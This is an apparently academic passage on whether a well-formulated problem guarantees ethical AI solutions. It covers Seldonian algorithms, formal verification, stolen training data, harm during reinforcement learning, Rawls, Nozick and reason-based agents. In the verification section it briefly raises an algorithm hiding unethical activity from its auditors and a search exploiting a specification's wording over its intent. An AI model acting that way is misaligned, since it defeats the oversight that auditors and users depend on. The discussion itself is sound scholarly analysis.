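Since a method can fail in so many ways, one reply is to require the method itself to give a guarantee. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019) propose this in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. The user supplies a function $g$ that measures undesirable behaviour, with a value above zero counting as unacceptable. If the algorithm $a$ returns the solution $a(D)$ from the data $D$, it must satisfy

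$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

So the probability that it returns an unacceptable solution is at most $\delta$, which the user also chooses. Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. A typical one uses part of its data to pick a candidate solution and the rest to test whether the candidate is acceptable with enough confidence. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

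Suppose the delivery firm will accept a planner that breaks the school rule on at most 5% of trips, and sets $\delta$ at 0.05. It runs the planner on 1,000 independent simulated trips and counts 20 violations, or 2%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives an upper limit on the true rate. With $n$ trials and an observed rate $\hat p$, the limit is

$$\hat p+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}=0.02+\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2000}}\approx 0.059.$$

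The firm can certify only about 5.9%, so the planner fails even though its observed rate is well below 5%. To certify 5% at the same observed rate, the firm needs the square-root term to be at most 0.03, which takes about 1,665 trials.

Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it works for any bounded measurement. An exact calculation for events that either happen or don't would certify a violation rate of at most about 2.9% from the same 1,000 trips, so the planner would pass. Both calculations give a valid guarantee, but Hoeffding's inequality rejects more good candidates. Neither can certify a rate of zero, because no finite number of trips without a violation rules out a rare one. A rule that allows no exceptions, such as the Bath order, therefore needs another kind of evidence.

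The guarantee also depends on how the firm uses the test. If it tries 20 unacceptable planners, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A Seldonian algorithm has to count such attempts as part of the method and set a stricter standard for each. The guarantee also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use. The models that Dubiński and colleagues studied would have passed a test of ordinary questions, however many it contained.

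Under this approach, the ethical requirement is still part of the problem. The user has to write $g$, and a poor choice of $g$ gives a reliable guarantee of the wrong property. But the sufficiency claim now covers only methods that return an acceptable solution with high probability and otherwise report that they have none.

### Checking candidates, whoever produced them

Another reply is to leave the method unchanged and check its output, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose to do with a verifier. If a sound verifier accepts only candidates that come with a valid proof, the firm cannot get a bad planner accepted by submitting more of them. But that holds only for the specification as written, and if the specification is faulty, a long search is good at finding a candidate that meets its wording but not its intent.

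A solution is easier to check under some formulations than under others. The clerk can quickly check a delivery plan against the two hard rules, but confirming that no other plan is faster may take as long as finding the fastest plan. If the rules alone guarantee an ethical plan, the clerk's check is enough, and the firm risks only a longer drive. If ethics is a penalty in the score, a plan may be acceptable only if it is the best one, which the clerk can't confirm quickly.

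The approach has made the most progress in software. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write programs together with proofs that the programs meet a formal specification, and a proof checker accepted or rejected each one. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and 27% in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs. A user can rely on an accepted program without knowing which model wrote it or what goals it learned in training. But these specifications describe the inputs and outputs of programs, which are far easier to state precisely than what a lorry may do near children.

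Critics doubt that the success will carry over to the physical world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that a proof applies to a model of the world and that most serious threats from AI are too complex to model accurately enough. He adds that a guarantee about a physical system would need continual inspection, because someone could alter the system or its surroundings after the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee is relative to the world model. Critics and proponents disagree about how good such models can become, and proofs about software provide little evidence on that.

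A certificate also covers a system only as it was when it was checked. Perrier notes that self-adjusting programs complicate ethical vetting, and raises the possibility that an algorithm could hide unethical activity from its auditors. A planner that keeps learning from each day's traffic may have a different policy by the end of the month. The firm can freeze the planner after the check, or check every plan before a lorry leaves the depot. Checking every plan takes more computing but still works after the planner changes.

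## Whether a solution can be wrong because of how it was reached

Checking a plan before the lorry leaves the depot shows what the lorry will do, but not how the firm obtained the plan. According to premise 6, whether a candidate is ethical does not depend on how anyone found it. The earlier example of the firm that secretly tracked its drivers' phones to find plan 4 casts doubt on that premise.

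### Two medical models

Suppose a developer trains a model on the records of 50,000 consenting patients to recommend which patients with chest pain need an urgent scan. A rival breaks into the developer's server, copies the records and the training program, and runs the program with the same random seed. This produces a second model with exactly the same internal numbers as the first, but the patients never agreed to the rival's use of their records.

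Most people would say that something is wrong in the second case, but the fault can't be in the model, because both models give the same recommendation for each patient and so miss the same heart attacks. If the candidates in $X$ are models, these two are a single candidate, which $E$ can't both contain and leave out. Premise 6 is then true by definition, as it was in the theory of contracts for software components, so a critic has to say that "ethical" describes more than the model.

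The obvious place to look for the wrong is in how the rival made the model. The rival wronged the patients by copying their records, and would have wronged them even if it had deleted the model an hour later without showing it to anyone.

It is harder to say whether using the model is also wrong. A hospital that installs the rival's model gives its patients the same care as one that installs the original. But if it pays for the model, it rewards theft, and the people whose records the rival took may object for as long as anyone profits from those records. If both models are on sale, the hospital can buy the original. If only the rival's is available, refusing it means worse care for patients who had no part in the theft, and reasonable people will disagree about whether that is acceptable.

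The hospital can't settle the matter by testing the file, because the two files are identical. It needs a record of where the data came from.

### Harm during learning

A learning agent can also do harm during training, while its policy is still poor. In her master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Lisa Dargasz describes a robot that carries parcels across a narrow bridge and can push people into the river if it bumps into them. After training for 30,000 episodes in an ethical environment of the kind that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues design, one agent pushed nobody in 1,000 test episodes.

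The training took place in a simulator, where nobody could be hurt. On a real bridge it would have been dangerous, because such learners sometimes choose a random action to see what happens. Suppose the robot does this on one step in ten, and one of its four directions would push a person standing beside it. Each encounter then carries a 2.5% risk of a random push. With one encounter per episode, the robot would push about 750 people into the river over 30,000 episodes, in addition to those it pushes early on, before it has learned to avoid them.

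The theorem about ethical environments does not cover harm to people while the agent learns on the real bridge, because it concerns the policy that the agent ends up with. This harm would also be needless, because the designer has to calculate the ethical policy before training starts, and planning can arrive at the same policy as learning without hurting anyone.

Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) point out in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* that a shield can protect people during training as well as afterwards. But to do so, the designer has to know which actions are dangerous before the agent tries them. In Dargasz's system, a separate network learns this from tens of thousands of simulated episodes.

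An agent can fail at its task if the shield is added only after training. In one of Dargasz's tests, a person stood permanently on the bridge on the shortest route. An agent trained without the shield learned to cross that bridge. When the shield was turned on, the agent kept trying the blocked route and delivered no parcels in 1,000 episodes. An agent trained with the shield took the other bridge and delivered every parcel without pushing anyone.

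### Cakes, trials and bets

Sometimes the moral quality of an outcome depends entirely on the procedure that produced it. Rawls calls this pure procedural justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1999) and contrasts it with perfect and imperfect procedural justice.

In perfect procedural justice, people know in advance what a fair result is and have a procedure that is sure to produce it. Rawls's example is a cake to be shared equally. One person cuts and takes the last piece, so he cuts equal slices to make his own as large as possible. Imperfect procedural justice also has an independent standard for the result, but no procedure is sure to meet it. A criminal trial should convict all and only the guilty, yet even a well-run trial sometimes convicts an innocent person. Pure procedural justice has no independent standard. If people make a series of fair bets, voluntarily and without cheating, any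 final distribution of money is fair.

The sufficiency claim resembles the cake example because people can define the set $E$ before looking for a solution, just as they can agree on equal slices before cutting the cake. A machine that weighs the slices to the gram would divide the cake as well as a cutter who takes the last piece. A learner that usually finds an ethical policy is more like a trial, since the standard is clear but the method can fail. The possibility of failure is a problem for premise 5 rather than premise 6.

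Gambling is a counterexample to premise 6. Suppose four friends start with £100 each and end with £250, £150, nothing and nothing. Nobody has a complaint if the money changed hands through fair bets, but the losers do if the winners picked their pockets. Rawls insists that the fair procedure must actually be carried out. Almost any distribution could have come from fair bets, so the fact that a distribution could have arisen this way doesn't make it fair.

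How widely this objection applies depends on whether the candidate solutions are outcomes or policies. Suppose a hospital has one dose and two patients with equal claims to it. The outcome "treat Adams" is fair if Adams won a lottery and unfair if the receptionist chose him out of favoritism, so nobody can judge it without knowing how it was reached. But an inspector can tell that the policy "hold a lottery and treat the winner" is fair by reading it. A designer can therefore handle many such cases by making policies the candidates, as long as the chosen policy is actually carried out. This doesn't help if the complaint is about how someone chose the policy. If the patients had a right to vote on how to allocate the dose, a director who imposes a lottery denies them that right, even if the lottery is fair.

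Rawls adds that a utilitarian always has an independent standard, the greatest net satisfaction, and so judges every institution by how well it serves that end. This standard does not commit utilitarians to premise 6, because they count suffering during training as much as suffering afterwards, and comparing only the finished policies leaves 750 people out of the sum.

### Limits on what anyone may do

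In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick treats rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, rather than as goals themselves. Course notes from Pomona College explain this with a sheriff who can execute one innocent person to prevent a riot that would kill ten innocent people. The sheriff should carry out the execution if his goal is to minimise innocent deaths, but he may not if the right to life is a side constraint, even though more innocent people will die. According to Essential Scholars (2022), Nozick bases such constraints on each person's capacity to shape a life according to a plan, which is why nobody may use people as means to others' ends.

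Suppose a company could steal 1,000 patient records to build a security tool that would prevent the theft of 10,000. If the company formulates its problem as minimising the total number of records stolen by anyone, the best solution includes its own theft, unless a side constraint forbids stealing.

When the AI system itself acts, designers can write side constraints into the problem as hard rules. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, argue for explicit rules with the example of a hospital robot. A patient needs resuscitation, but helping would drain the robot's battery and leave it unable to help later patients. If recharging now would save an expected 1.5 lives later, a robot that maximizes expected lives saved would leave to recharge. Baum and colleagues think it should stay, partly because people who saw it leave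 would not trust it. A duty to stay and help goes further than Nozick's constraints, which forbid harming people but don't require anyone to rescue them. Under those constraints, the sheriff in the Pomona College notes may save the ten by permissible means but doesn't have to.

However, a side constraint applies to the developer as well as the robot. The constraints in an ordinary formulation only restrict which models count as solutions, so a developer could steal records, train an excellent model on them, and still satisfy every constraint.

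### Methods that suit some moral theories

The method a developer chooses may limit which ethical requirements the system can follow, even if the developer wrongs nobody. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) questions what he calls the "simple thesis", the idea that engineers can solve the technical problem of alignment first and then load in whatever values people choose.

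Gabriel concentrates on reinforcement learning. Maximising total reward is much like following a consequentialist theory, which judges actions by their outcomes. Other theories fit less easily, since some require only that people have enough of certain goods, and others recognise rights that rule out some actions however good the outcome. Gabriel thinks it may be difficult to guarantee that a system that mainly optimises will respect rights. The most promising approach he found was constrained optimisation, but designers have to specify the constraints fully in advance, and the resulting systems tend to respect them only approximately. Kantian and contractualist theories require an agent to understand what a reason is and to test reasons, which was beyond most systems in 2020. Language models can now discuss moral reasons fluently, so this obstacle is smaller, but their fluency doesn't show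 that those reasons govern what they do.

Gabriel thinks the methods engineers use may influence which values they can encode, and he wants developers to aim deliberately for systems that are open to many values. *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (2021) supports him by arguing that technical elements unrelated to reward might best serve certain moral demands. Skalse and Abate's proof that a single reward can't give ethics complete priority in a ranking of all policies also supports him, at least for methods that depend on such a reward.

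One response is to restate other moral theories in terms of outcomes. A designer could define the sheriff's reward so that "I execute an innocent person" counts as worse than any number of deaths caused by rioters, which would rule out the execution. But if one execution today would save the sheriff from carrying out two next week, executing today earns the higher reward, even though the side constraint still forbids it. Dargasz notes that philosophers disagree about whether every moral theory can be restated this way.

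Gabriel's argument concerns how the choice of method can shape the problem formulation. It doesn't show that identical systems can differ morally, so it doesn't refute premise 6. A team that has already chosen an algorithm that accepts only numerical rewards will write its ethical requirements as rewards, and a requirement that doesn't fit that form may be left out of the formulation. The available data and algorithms shaped CarCorp's definition of a good lead in much the same way.

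### Right reasons and stable character

Some philosophers also hold that an agent acts well only if it acts for the right reasons. Two route planners might both avoid the school street every morning, one because children are arriving and the other because traffic there is slow. Many people would trust the first planner more.

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposes an agent that acts on explicit reasons. The agent stores rules that link facts to obligations, such as that someone in the water must be rescued, along with the rules' order of priority. A moral judge corrects the agent case by case, and a shield restricts it to actions that conform to its reasons.

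Dargasz built a first version of the reason-based agent and compared it with the agent from the ethical environment. On the bridge, the duty to rescue someone from the water can conflict with the duty not to push a person who is in the way. The judge taught the reason-based agent to put the rescue first.

| Result in 1,000 test episodes | Reason-based agent | Agent from the ethical environment |
|---|---|---|
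| Episodes in which someone needed rescuing | 631 | 874 |
| Successful rescues | 631 | 874 |
| Pushes off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The first row differs because the reason-based agent often delivered its parcel, which ended the episode, before anyone fell in. All 44 pushes happened when its two duties conflicted. The other agent had learned that there was time to wait for the bridge to clear, so it had better outcomes without representing any reasons. Dargasz objects that this agent relied on peculiarities of the simulation, such as how long a person stays afloat, which a robot at a real river wouldn't know.

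Both agents did badly when Dargasz changed the setting. After she moved the spot where people fell in, the reason-based agent made 99 rescues in 396 episodes that called for one, and the other agent made 61 in 791. In another test, she moved a person who had been blocking one bridge to the other bridge. The reason-based agent then pushed someone 438 times in 1,000 episodes. The other agent did so 195 times, though it also failed to deliver more than half its parcels. The reason-based agent still had its rule against pushing people, but the rule did not protect them because the network that should have detected the danger had learned to associate it with the original bridge. The reason-based agent was easier to repair, because Dargasz could retrain some of its parts and keep the rest.

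Ghasemi and Crowley look to virtue ethics, which puts character first. They object that rules are brittle when situations are ambiguous or changing, and that a single reward hides trade-offs between values. They treat a virtue as a disposition of the whole policy, a fairly stable habit that persists when incentives, partners or surroundings change. An examiner could test for honesty by giving the agent new partners or reversing its incentives. One method they discuss starts from a template of virtuous behaviour and trains the agent to maximise

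$$\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda L.$$

Here $R$ is the task reward, $L$ measures how far the agent's action probabilities depart from the template, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to that departure. Their paper is a research agenda with no experiments of its own, and they acknowledge that the template is harder to write for more complex problems.

These tests examine behaviour in a wider range of situations. A planner that avoids the school street only because of traffic will use it on quiet mornings, so a formulation that covers them excludes that planner. To this extent, a designer can write good reasons and good character into the problem, and premise 6 holds. It fails only if two agents that would act identically in every possible situation can still differ morally. Someone who believes that virtue must come from practice might think they can. On that view, a new machine given a copy of an honest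 agent's policy isn't thereby honest, because it hasn't practised honesty.

A natural reply is that an artefact should be judged by what it does, not by its motives. Baum, Hermanns and Speith take a similar view of autonomous systems, which they do not regard as full moral agents. They want machine ethics, for now, to constrain behaviour rather than aim at true moral decision-making. But they don't think good behaviour is enough to justify trust. They also want systems that can explain their decisions, because a patient who sees the hospital robot pass her door can't tell whether it is going to a more urgent case or has broken down. A designer can require a correct explanation in the problem, since giving one is also something a system does.

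This reply is convincing against complaints about reasons and character, at least for machines without motives of their own. It does not answer the complaints about stolen records or dangerous training, because those concern how developers treated people.

### Making the method part of the solution

A better defence of premise 6 accepts these complaints and includes them in the problem. Let $M$ be the set of methods, and let each candidate be a pair $(x,m)$, a model together with the way someone made it. The new formulation $C^+$ adds requirements on the making. For example, every patient whose record the developer uses must have agreed, and nobody may come to harm during training. If $E^+$ is the set of pairs that are ethical in both respects, the claim becomes

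$$S(C^+)\subseteq E^+\subseteq X\times M.$$

The two medical models are now different candidates, $(x,m_1)$ and $(x,m_2)$, and only the first is a solution. Premise 6 is no longer a problem, because each candidate includes the morally relevant facts about how the model was made.

But this defence gives up the phrase "whatever method found it". Under the original claim, a developer with the right problem could use any method in $M$ that solved it. In the enlarged problem, the method is part of the answer, and burglary is a wrong answer. The developer still has the useful freedom to vary anything the requirements leave open, such as the programming language. But someone must first decide which features of a method matter morally, and the original claim was attractive because it seemed to make that decision unnecessary. Requiring only "an ethical method" would be as circular as the rule "be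 ethical".

The enlarged problem also requires a hospital that buys the model to examine consent forms and training logs as well as test results. The forms and logs may be incomplete or forged, and no test of the finished model can replace them, because the burglar's model would pass it too.

A defender who wants to keep "whatever method found it" can instead use "ethical" to describe only how a system behaves in use. Premise 6 is then true, both medical models can be ethical, and the burglary is a separate matter for the courts. This position is coherent. People often accept, similarly, that a bridge may be safe even though its owner underpaid the builders and still owes them wages. But this use of "ethical" makes the sufficiency claim weaker than it sounds, and a hospital told that every solution is ethical may not think to ask where the records came from.
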